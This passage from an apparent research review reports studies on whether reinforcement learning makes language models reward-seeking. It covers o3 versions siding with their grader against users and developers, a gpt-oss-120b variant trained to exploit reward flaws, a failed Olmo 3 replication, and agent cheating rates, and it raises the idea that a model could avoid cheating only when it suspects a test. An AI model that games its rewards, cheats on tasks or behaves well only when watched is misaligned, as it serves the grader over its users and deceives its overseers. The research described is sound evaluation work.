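Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This method also helps with the problem of test-like prompts. It changes what the model believes about the grader but keeps the task the same, so a fixed response to the task's wording could not explain a resulting change in behaviour.

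To check that the method detects reward-seeking, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. According to Apollo Research, this version's average shift towards the grader's preference was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, independent researcher vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or o3's training may have been unusual. Neither study varied only the diversity of training, so the prediction about diversity still rests mainly on toy models and theory.

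Results from recent commercial models suggest that developers can make cheating, a likely symptom of reward-seeking, rare. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other developers, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates of 10% or more. A low rate is good for users, but a reward-seeking model would also have a reason not to cheat if it recognised that it was being tested for cheating.
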